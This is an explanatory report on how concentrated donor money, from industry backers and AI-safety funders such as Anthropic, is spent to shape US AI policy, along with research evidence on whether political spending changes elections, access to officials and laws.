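# Can concentrated donor spending durably shape AI policy, and at what cost to legitimacy?

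## What is concentrated donor spending, and who is spending on AI policy?

Concentrated donor spending is political money that comes mostly from a few people or companies and is meant to influence one area of policy. The funders usually spread it across election committees, advocacy groups, think tanks and research, and the recipients often share staff and goals. Funders who coordinate money across several organisations form an issue donor network. In the United States, such networks have campaigned on school choice, gun control and, more recently, cryptocurrency.

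AI joined that list in August 2025, when technology investors and an executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Leading the Future with about $100 million. In the election cycle that ended in November 2026, AI super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two kinds of donor. Industry donors are companies, executives and investors who want AI rules that suit their business. AI-safety donors fund politics mainly because they fear severe harm from advanced AI and want stronger safeguards. Some donors belong to both groups, which complicates most arguments about them.

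### The legal channels

US law gives donors several ways to push a policy, and the public can see some of them much better than others.

Hard money, a donation made directly to a candidate's campaign, is the most open kind of political money. Campaigns report who gave it, and the law caps it. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, lets an individual give a candidate $3,500 per election in the 2025–2026 cycle, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). National party committees may take $44,300 a year from one person (FEC, *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*). A donor with $25 million to spend therefore needs another route, because that sum is about 3,570 times what one person may give one candidate in a cycle.

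Two court rulings in 2010 opened the other route. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ended the ban on corporations and unions paying for campaign advertising. It reasoned that independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with a campaign, do not corrupt the candidate. The ruling concerned spending and left in place a $5,000 limit on what a person could give to a committee, even one that only ran its own advertisements. SpeechNow.org, a group that wanted to pool individuals' money for such advertisements, challenged the limit, and in March 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the group. In a passage quoted in Next TV's *D.C. Court Rules Campaign Contribution Limits On Individuals is Unconstitutional*, the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, the government has no anti-corruption reason to limit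 gifts to a group that does nothing else. The court upheld the disclosure rules, as Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* notes.

Both cases made the super PAC possible, and the second let individuals give without limit. A super PAC may take and spend any amount, but it must name its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. The Institute for Free Speech's *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2018) calls the rulings a major advance for free speech, while Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that they let a tiny, wealthy faction dominate elections and drown out everyone else.

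A 501(c)(4) group, named for a section of the tax code, is an advocacy nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors publicly. It may do some election work as long as that is not its "primary" activity. Lawyers have usually read this as less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The group can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the group as the donor, not the people who funded the group. Election spending whose original donors stay hidden in this way is called dark money. "Election work" is also loosely defined. One 501(c)(4) group ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urging viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, it did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

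Charitable grants are the form of donor spending least directly connected to elections. They pay for think tanks, fellowships and academic research, and the charities that receive them cannot legally support or oppose candidates. Private foundations list their grants in tax filings, so the grants are often easy to find, but their effects are hard to trace. A grant might pay for a paper that a legislator's aide reads two years later, or for a fellow who spends a year advising a congressional office, and no filing connects either one to a clause in a bill.

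Companies also lobby in their own names. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. AI super PACs had put less into congressional races by June 2026, $43.3 million, but attracted far more attention.

### Durability and legitimacy

A donor who wins an election or a legislative vote may still gain very little if the resulting law doesn't last. A law is durable if it survives a change of government, a court challenge, pre-emption and amendment with its main requirements intact. Pre-emption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Congress has already considered it for AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have frozen state AI laws, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions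 on the midterms* (2026). Amendment can weaken a law less visibly. A statute is not durable if legislators remove its penalties, even if it stays on the books for decades.

Legitimacy has two senses, and people who argue about money in politics often switch between them. One is public acceptance, which means that people in fact regard a policy, and the way it was made, as rightful. Polls and votes give evidence about that. The other is justified authority, which means that lawmakers made the policy in a way that people have good reason to accept. Whether they did is a matter of argument, and depends on things like whether those affected had a fair say and could find out who was paying.

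Voters may be content with a law only because they have never heard who funded the campaign for it, and they may resent a law that came out of an open and fair process. Popularity is therefore weaker evidence of legitimacy than donors on both sides like to suggest. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its first large political gift, it cited polling in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI (Anthropic, 2026). That is good evidence that the public shares the general aim, but not that one company, or a few dozen donors, should have an outsized say in which safeguards reach a legislature.

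Backlash here means opposition caused by how someone funded or promoted a policy, beyond opposition to the policy itself. It is a loss of public acceptance. Whether it is deserved is a question about justified authority.

### The industry donors

Leading the Future is the largest network. According to Citation Needed, Molly White's publication, its lead super PAC passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and to American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A linked 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. The founders copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two networks share a strategist. Having an arm for each party lets the same donors back allies in both parties' primaries.

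A few people gave nearly all of the network's money. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, account for $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Those gifts make up all but about $1 million of the $75.8 million that the network's three super PACs had raised by June 2026. Other donors added little to the total. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity among them.

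Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give it $50 million, but the second half, due in early 2026, never came. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff that the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company and that the couple had no plans to give more, according to messages described in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman had always described the gift as personal, and ten days before that message OpenAI had stated that no outside political group spoke for it. Some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

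Meta runs a separate operation aimed at the states. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that in 2025 Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups, one for California and one for state candidates across the country. Meta has since funded super PACs in Texas, and it shares another with Google for California legislative races. This spending gets less attention than the congressional spending, but state legislatures have passed most existing AI laws.

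Innovation Council Action is newer and closer to the White House. It is a 501(c)(4) group backed by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and plans to score lawmakers on their support for the president's AI agenda before deciding whom to help, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It has pledged to spend about $100 million. Its reported donors include the Winklevoss twins, who made their money in cryptocurrency, and people around Elon Musk's company xAI.

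### The AI-safety donors

The Public First network formed months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Two former members of Congress lead it: Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah. The network's parent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with three allied super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First.

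Anthropic is the best-known funder. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and in July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. For two months after the first gift, almost nobody outside the two organisations knew about this restriction. News organisations reported that Anthropic was paying for election campaigns, and neither the company nor the group corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer, a publication on AI policy, asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer argued that the confusion had helped Public First, because politicians and other donors thought it could match Leading the Future.

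The restriction matters, but Anthropic's gift can still indirectly allow more election spending. The tax rule compares a group's election work with its total spending. If the limit is one half, each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on public education allows almost a dollar of election spending from someone else, though Transformer suggested the workable limit might be much lower. The gift can also pay for policy work that other donors would otherwise have to fund.

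People at Anthropic have separately given money that campaigns can use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Amodei and five employees together gave over $2.2 million, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). Carson has said that employees of OpenAI and Google have donated too.

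An older group of AI-safety donors, who were funding AI policy work years before either super PAC network existed, works mainly through charitable grants. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) directs the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded AI safety research, policy institutes and fellowships that place technical specialists in government. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, funds research and advocacy organisations in the same field. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that both makes grants and campaigns in public.

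### Raised, pledged and spent

Headlines about AI money often add together sums that mean different things. The two main networks looked like this in the first half of 2026:

| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total the network said it had raised | over $140 million (April) | over $80 million (June) |
| Gifts to its three super PACs in public filings (June) | $75.8 million | $9.1 million |
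| Spent on congressional races (end of June) | over $24 million | about $20 million |

The first row gives the networks' own figures, which Axios reported for Leading the Future and later for Public First in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The second row comes from Citation Needed and the third from CNBC. For Leading the Future, the gap between the first two rows could be money held by Build American AI and state committees, or pledges that donors had not yet paid. The Brockmans' missing $25 million makes the second explanation plausible. The Public First network held most of its money in its 501(c)(4) group. Its super PACs also appear to have spent more than they took in, probably because super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two but report their donors only monthly or quarterly.

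On total fundraising, then, Leading the Future was well ahead. On actual election spending by midsummer the two were close.

Campaign Legal Center's broader figure of over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors covers gifts to both sides, and to dark money groups as well as super PACs. No figure is complete. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* notes that companies also pay into business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, so the true amount of corporate election spending is unknown and must be higher than the reported amount.

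### What they want from the law

Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. It argues that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, denies that it opposes state laws as such and points to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. Leading the Future backed the weaker version of that bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after persuading legislators to soften its reporting requirements and penalties. The group then spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed for the stronger version and was running for Congress.

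The Public First network wants AI companies to be open about their models' risks, and it has fought attempts to override state laws. It also supports export controls on advanced chips and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July Anthropic was asking for considerably more than transparency, with mandatory testing of the riskiest models, independent evaluation, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute goes further. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

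The two networks agree on more than their advertisements suggest. Both want protections for children online, and both say they would accept a federal law that displaces state ones. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, pre-emption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". The networks mainly disagree about how demanding the federal law must be before states give up their own. Anthropic's position in February was that Congress would have to enact stronger safeguards first. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, has called overriding state laws the foundation of anything his party does on AI.

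### Safety money with a stake in AI

Some AI-safety donors, like industry donors, have money at stake. Anthropic sells AI models and competes directly with OpenAI, and Amodei and many of the company's employees own shares. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in the same round.

Critics cited by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its business, and White has said that the fight between the networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic replies that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare small competitors. This reply is partly persuasive, because a government with the power to block dangerous models could block Anthropic's, and few companies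 ask for that purely as a commercial tactic. But requiring everyone to adopt Anthropic's existing safety practices would also remove a cost disadvantage against less careful rivals, and chip export controls hold back its Chinese rivals. Anthropic would have reason to support much the same laws whether it was motivated by fear of AI or commercial interest, so the donations alone cannot show which motive is behind them.

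Outsiders cannot tell whether much of the Public First network's money comes from people who own part of an AI company. Public First Action said in June that it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Most of the rest came from donors whom the group does not have to name.

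## Does political money change who wins and what officials do?

Both AI networks spend on the theory that money changes who wins elections or how the winners behave. The evidence for these effects varies widely. Advertising moves few votes in general elections and probably more in primaries. Donors seem to get meetings that other constituents don't. It is less clear whether their money changes the law, partly because some of their influence may come from money they never spend.

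### The trouble with correlations

In 2020 the higher-spending candidate won 87.71% of US House races. Maxwell (2022) argues in *Money's Not Enough* that this figure shows very little about whether spending wins elections, because contributions often reflect how attractive a candidate already is to voters. Maxwell's publisher, the Institute for Free Speech, opposes limits on political spending, but the point is right. A popular incumbent raises more than an obscure challenger and would often win with half as much.

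The institute also looked at 21 House primaries in competitive districts where no incumbent was running. Lower-spending candidates won close to 30% of them, compared with 12% of House general elections. This isn't strong evidence either way, because 30% of 21 races is only about six, and donors look for promising candidates in primaries too.

Studies of how legislators vote have the same problem. Legislators who take an industry's money tend to vote its way, but the industry may have chosen them because they already agreed with it. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that the bias can also run in the opposite direction. If donors skip their safe allies and give only to wavering legislators, the recipients might side with the donors less often than other legislators do, even if every contribution increased the recipient's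 support. So neither a strong nor a weak correlation between contributions and votes shows whether the money had an effect.

Kenkel and Meisels note that spending by one side may prompt the other to spend more, so the effects on the election result can cancel out.

Researchers get around these problems with experiments, which randomly assign which voters or officials receive a message, and natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the amount of money for reasons unrelated to the candidates. Harvey (2020) used *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruling that ended limits on campaign spending in state elections in 26 states, as a natural experiment. The majority in that case reasoned that campaign spending is a result of a candidate's support and not a cause of it. If the majority had been right, ending the limits should have changed little. Harvey found that Republican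 vote shares rose in those states and that more Republicans ran for office.

### Advertising and votes

Most experiments on campaign persuasion have found very small effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign randomly chose which voters to contact by mail, phone or doorstep visit, and researchers compared the votes of those who were and weren't contacted. In general elections, contact during the last two months raised a candidate's share of the vote by 0.13 percentage points on average. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

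Earlier contact looked more effective at first. When campaigns reached voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured opinion immediately, the average effect was about two points. In the studies that measured again later, the effect had disappeared. A donor who buys advertising in the spring and sees the polls move may be paying for an effect that won't last until November.

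These experiments test mail and canvassing much more than television, which takes a large share of congressional campaign budgets. The better evidence on television comes from the boundaries between US media markets. Regulators assign each county to a market, and campaigns buy airtime for the whole market, so neighbours on either side of a boundary can see very different amounts of advertising. Before the 2008 presidential election, stations serving Fayette County, Illinois, aired thousands of presidential ads in sixty days, while those serving neighbouring Shelby County aired fewer than twenty.

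*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared pairs of counties across three presidential elections. When the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between their vote shares shifted by about half a percentage point in that candidate's favor. Total turnout hardly changed.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the method to over 4,500 contests between 2000 and 2018, and also ran a broader comparison of all counties with advertising data. They estimated what a candidate gains from airing 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months of a general election:

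| Office | Gain in vote share (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| President | 0.02–0.03 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

Ads matter more when voters know less about the candidates, and each vote gained costs less. That cost is about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. The effects are still small. A House candidate who went from an extreme advertising disadvantage to an extreme advantage would gain about 0.9 points, which would change the result only in a close race.

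The television studies reach different conclusions about how ads work. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that ads mostly changed which party's supporters turned out. Sides and colleagues found little sign of this and concluded that ads mainly persuade people who were going to vote anyway. The size of the effect for minor offices suggests that persuasion matters more. If ads worked by bringing out more Democrats, for example, those voters would help every Democrat on the ballot about equally, so an ad for a state treasurer candidate would help that candidate little more than the others.

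In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested whether a small average effect might hide large effects in particular settings. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments in which 34,000 people saw either one or more of 49 political ads or, in the control group, a car insurance ad. The political ads moved voting intentions by 0.7 points on average, too little to distinguish from zero. Attack ads were about as effective as positive ones, and ads from outside groups about as effective as those from campaigns. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised online ads across voting precincts and also found only a small effect on vote share.

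### Why primaries differ

The main reason to expect advertising to have more effect in a primary than in a general election is that all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. Many voters also haven't heard of any of the candidates. In a general election, even someone who knows nothing else about the candidates can choose by party, and an ad has to overcome that preference.

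The experiments suggest the same thing, though imprecisely. Kalla and Broockman averaged seven estimates from primaries and found an effect of 4.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.4. By far the most precise of the seven estimates, from a study of campaign mail, was 1.4 points. The evidence from ballot measures, which also lack party labels, is firmer, with an average effect of 3.2 points and an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Bird and Peress, using different methods, found that television ads raised candidates' vote shares in presidential primaries between 2000 and 2016.

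Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found no clear difference in effect between ads shown during the primaries and ads shown later. That is a reason not to assume that primary voters are easy to persuade, but the study is weak evidence about House primaries. The ads were mostly about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and nearly everyone had an opinion about them. They also asked participants about their vote in the general election, not in a primary.

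A donor also faces less competition in a primary. The parties' main super PACs rarely spend large sums on primaries, which leaves outside groups free to dominate, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that outside groups paid for 89% of television, digital and radio advertising in the 2026 Texas congressional runoffs, up from 29% in 2020. Unite America put outside spending in the 2026 Chicago-area races at over $50 million, nearly 40% more than all the candidates combined.

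Suppose an outside group's mail reaches 25,000 of the 40,000 people who vote in a two-candidate House primary. The number of votes its candidate gains is 25,000 multiplied by the mail's average effect on each voter. The rival loses each vote the candidate gains, so the margin changes by twice that number.

| Assumed effect on voters reached | Votes gained | Change in margin (votes) | Change in margin (percentage points) |
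| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 points (general-election average) | 33 | 65 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 points (most precise primary estimate) | 350 | 700 | 1.75 |
| 4.5 points (primary average) | 1,125 | 2,250 | 5.6 |

If the group sends the same mail to 25,000 voters in a general election with 300,000 votes cast, the general-election effect would move the margin by 65 votes, or 0.02 percentage points. The shift in the middle row of the table is about 80 times larger. Low turnout accounts for a factor of 7.5, because each vote is a bigger share of the total. The rest comes from the larger effect on each voter, which is less certain.

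The result is less certain than the table suggests. The confidence interval for primaries runs from a loss of 350 votes to a gain of about 2,600. If the rival's allies send as much mail, most of the gain disappears. In a crowded field, the new votes come from several candidates, so the lead over the strongest of them grows by less than the table implies. A gain of 1.75 points is enough to win only a close primary. But issue donors can choose which primaries to enter, and that may help them more than slightly better ads.

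### Does giving money get donors a meeting?

A donor may care more about what officials do after the election than about who wins. Influencing officials usually starts with a meeting, and Kalla and Broockman ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on that step.

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of all 191 House members of one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill, requesting meetings with about a dozen of the group's local members. Everyone who would attend had given money to political campaigns. In the emails to 64 offices, chosen at random from groups of similar offices, CREDO called the attendees "local campaign donors". In the emails to the other 127, it called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same, and CREDO did not claim in either version that the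 attendees had given to the legislator whose office it was emailing.

The researchers ranked officials by seniority before looking at the results, and then counted how often each office offered someone at or above each rank:

| Most senior person offered | Called constituents | Called donors | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
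| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

People described as donors were only slightly more likely to get any meeting, but between three and four times as likely to get one with a senior official. Because the offices that read the word "donors" were chosen at random, shared ideology can't explain the gap, although it might explain one in a study of ordinary meetings.

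The experiment's most important result rests on a small number of meetings. The senior meetings in the third row work out to 12 among the 64 "donor" offices and 7 among the 127 others, so the ratio would have changed considerably if a few offices had decided differently. The experiment is better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

It is also unclear why the word worked. Offices may have hoped for contributions, thought that donors knew more about policy, or thought that a group that mentioned donations cared more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman argue that the effect on political equality is the same in each case, since most people can't afford to become donors. That seems right, but a reformer would need to know which explanation was true to fix the problem.

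The experiment also did not show that meetings change policy. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. That is too little data to tell whether access helped. Kalla and Broockman expect wealthy donors who write large cheques to do at least as well as CREDO's members, who got better access because of a few words in an email. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it.

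For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (2020) sent public records requests to municipalities in five states. Unlike the congressional study, they found no evidence that officials treated political donors better than other engaged citizens. The two results are largely compatible, because the law obliges officials to answer a records request, while a chief of staff has limited time and can decline a meeting. The comparison groups also differed, and an "engaged citizen" may sound more important to a town hall than a "constituent" does to a congressional scheduler. The two studies suggest that donors get special treatment where officials have discretion and little time, as they do in most of the meetings an AI lobbyist would want.

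### Does the law change?

The Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United ruling let researchers test whether election spending changes policy. The case concerned federal elections, but it also forced 23 states to drop their own bans on independent expenditures by corporations, and 15 of those states had also banned union spending. Because the Court imposed this change, it can't simply reflect a state's own drift towards business-friendly politics. Among states with consistent records, independent expenditures rose after the ruling by 127% where a ban had ended and by 48% elsewhere.

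In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) found that the *Citizens United* ruling lowered the top corporate tax rate by about 4% in the affected states, so a 7% rate would have become about 6.7%. The fall was about 8% in the eight states that had banned corporate spending but not union spending. Laws on civil lawsuits also became more favorable to companies. Policies on abortion, gun control and the government's power to take private property did not change significantly.

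That pattern matters because Republicans also did very well in 2010. If a general shift to the right had caused the tax cuts, abortion and gun laws should have shifted right as well.

In *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022) used the same ruling and found no significant effect on state tax rates, tax revenue or the special tax breaks states offer individual firms. They concluded that the spending did not affect state tax policy.

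The difference comes partly from how each team chose its comparison. Gilens and colleagues compared each affected state with a "synthetic" one, a weighted mix of unaffected states whose tax rates had closely followed that state's before 2010. Slattery and colleagues think this method leaves too much to the researcher's judgement. They compared the average percentage change in 21 states that had lost a ban with the change in 27 states that never had one. This assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same pace without the ruling. Tax rates before 2010 support that assumption when changes are measured in percentages, but not in percentage points. Gilens and colleagues also stopped in 2016, while Slattery and colleagues continued to 2020.

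But the two results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Slattery and colleagues' best estimate was that the top corporate tax rate fell by about 5%, slightly more than Gilens and colleagues found. Slattery and colleagues' estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a fall of that size from no change, and could rule out only changes larger than about 10 to 20%. Their finding of "no significant effect" therefore doesn't show that there was no effect.

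The studies do conflict on one point. If corporate money caused the tax cuts, the effect should be clearest in states where unions did not gain the same freedom to spend. Gilens and colleagues found an effect twice as large in those states. Slattery and colleagues found no effect there either, and their estimate was more precise than the one for their full sample. This casts doubt on the 8% figure and, to a lesser extent, on the 4% figure.

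Citizens United may have lowered business taxes slightly, but it clearly didn't let companies rewrite state tax codes. The evidence that it affected who holds office is stronger. Gilens and colleagues cite three studies that found Republican gains in state legislatures after the ruling. Those gains fit Harvey's results from the 1970s and also the evidence on television, since few voters know much about their state legislators.

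Slattery and colleagues offer another explanation for their result, and it applies to every study of this kind. Ending a ban on one form of spending may have changed little because companies could already lobby and their executives could already donate as individuals. These studies measure what one extra legal channel adds, and the total influence of money could be much larger.

### Lobbying and the advantage of the status quo

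*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed a sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues for about four years. The better-funded side did not reliably win, and policy did not change on roughly six issues in ten.

Companies, trade groups, unions and advocacy organisations joined mixed coalitions on these issues, and wealthy groups were frequently on both sides. Defenders of existing policy also had a large advantage, because a new federal law has to get through committees, pass both chambers and be signed by the president, and opponents can block it at any of these stages.

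This evidence suggests that a donor gets more from a dollar spent blocking a law than from one spent passing it. It doesn't mean money is otherwise useless, because a study that starts with today's rules can miss much of what money achieved in the past. Those rules already reflect earlier fights, which well-funded groups may have won.

In AI policy, each side sometimes has the advantage of defending the status quo. Industry donors who want federal pre-emption need Congress to act, as do safety donors who want mandatory federal testing of dangerous models. But safety donors who want to keep existing state laws only have to block a federal bill that would override them, and industry donors who want no new federal duties only have to block bills that would impose them.

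### Money held in reserve

Spending figures leave out the effect of deterrence. Legislators who know that a wealthy donor punishes a certain vote may avoid casting it. The donor then has no reason to spend against them, and no payment appears in any public record. Deterrence works whenever legislators believe that the donor is watching the issue, that the donor would spend money in their race, and that this spending would hurt their chances.

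A threat of campaign spending can influence a legislator even if it is unlikely to be carried out. Suppose a legislator normally has a 90% chance of re-election. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that supporting a bill will bring a $5 million campaign against her, which would cut her chance of winning to 70%. Supporting the bill would then lower her overall chance of re-election by two points, to 88%. If few of her voters care about the issue, she may decide to drop the bill. A donor with $25 million could threaten 50 legislators in this way, since the money would pay for campaigns against five of them, and would spend none of it if all 50 dropped the bill.

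Deterrence can also make effective spending look useless. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators favour a bill. A donor spends $10 million against two of them, who narrowly survive and still vote for it. Fifteen other supporters change sides because they fear being targeted, so the bill fails with 45 votes. A researcher who compared spending with votes would find that the donor lost both races and that both targeted legislators still voted for the bill. The researcher would find no spending against the fifteen who changed sides. Kalla and Broockman compare this mistake to a police force deciding that guns play little part in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

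This could explain how advertising with such small effects might still influence policy. Politicians may overestimate how many votes ads move, and a cautious politician may pay close attention to a small chance of losing. Similarly, Gilens and colleagues argue that the ability of companies and unions to spend more when a law threatens their interests may matter most. Independent spending by these groups equalled only about a fifth of what candidates for governor and state legislature raised, which seems too little to change tax policy by itself.

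The evidence for deterrence is indirect. CREDO's donors got better meetings even though no one claimed they had given to the legislator they wanted to see, which suggests that offices respond to what people might give later. The Citizens United studies can also pick up some deterrence, because the ruling let groups threaten to spend as well as spend. But neither kind of study shows a legislator changing position out of fear. People who want to believe in the power of money can also use deterrence to explain away any study that finds no effect.

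Researchers could test whether the threat of donor spending influences legislators. If it does, legislators should change position or stop introducing bills soon after a donor announces a large fund or defeats a prominent politician, and before the donor spends anything in their own districts. The change should be greatest among those who fear a primary challenge. The threat should weaken if politicians see the donor keep losing elections.

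People who run issue donor networks often act as though their main goal is deterrence. The usual example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores also makes more sense as a warning to other legislators than as an effort to keep one person out of the 435-member House.

AI-safety donors can use the same method, which depends more on what politicians believe about the money than on how it can legally be spent. Until Anthropic disclosed that Public First Action could not spend the company's first gift on elections, a legislator weighing a vote on AI would have had reason to count that money as part of the threat.

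## When have donors focused on one issue changed the law?

Small groups of donors have helped change American law on smoking, marriage, public-sector unions and cryptocurrency. Such donors also helped build the legal movement behind the Supreme Court's conservative majority. In every case another factor, usually a shift in public opinion or party control, favored the same outcome, and nobody has worked out how much of the change was due to the money. Other donors spent heavily without changing the law.

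| Campaign | Donors' spending | Time taken | Main methods | Main opposition | Public opinion at the start | Legal result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobacco control | About $700 million (one foundation) | 5 years before much changed, 18 to the federal law | Research, state coalitions, a national campaign centre | Tobacco companies | Smoking already in decline | State taxes and smoking bans; federal regulation in 2009 |
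| Same-sex marriage | About $120 million | 22 years from the first big court win | Lawsuits, persuasion, ballot campaigns | Churches, conservative groups | 27% in favour (1996) | Right to marry nationwide, 2015 |
| Conservative legal movement | No reliable total | About 40 years | Law schools, lawyers' networks, test cases | Liberal legal groups | Mattered less, because judges decided | Major Supreme Court rulings |
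| Conservative state networks | No reliable total | Nearly 40 years to the biggest wins | Model bills, research, activists | Public-sector unions | Varied by issue | Limits on unions, among others |
| Crypto (Fairshake) | Over $130 million on the 2024 elections | About 2 years | Super PACs, lobbying | Consumer groups, some Democrats | Few voters cared | GENIUS Act, 2025 |
| Climate bill | No reliable total | Over a decade | Business alliances, media, lobbying | Fossil fuel companies, conservative groups | Broad but shallow support | None |
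| Protect Our Future | $28 million | Under a year | Spending in Democratic primaries | Rival candidates | Rarely a voting issue | None |

The spending figures aren't strictly comparable. The tobacco figure covers everything one foundation spent on tobacco, including medical help for people trying to quit, while the crypto figure covers only election spending.

### Joining a trend

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, began its tobacco programme in 1991 and had spent nearly $700 million on it by 2009. The programme started with research into which policies reduce smoking, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft history of the programme. One grant went to the economist Frank Chaloupka, who showed that higher prices cut smoking among teenagers and young adults, and campaigners used this finding to argue for higher cigarette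 taxes. The foundation's largest project, SmokeLess States, then paid for anti-smoking coalitions in most of the country. The foundation couldn't support lobbying, so the coalitions had to find matching money for it elsewhere.

The project ran from 1993 to 2004. In that time, 35 of the participating states raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51.3 cents a pack, and seven banned smoking in all workplaces, including restaurants and bars. Eight coalitions blocked pre-emption bills. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products, after a decade of work by a national campaign centre that the foundation had paid for.

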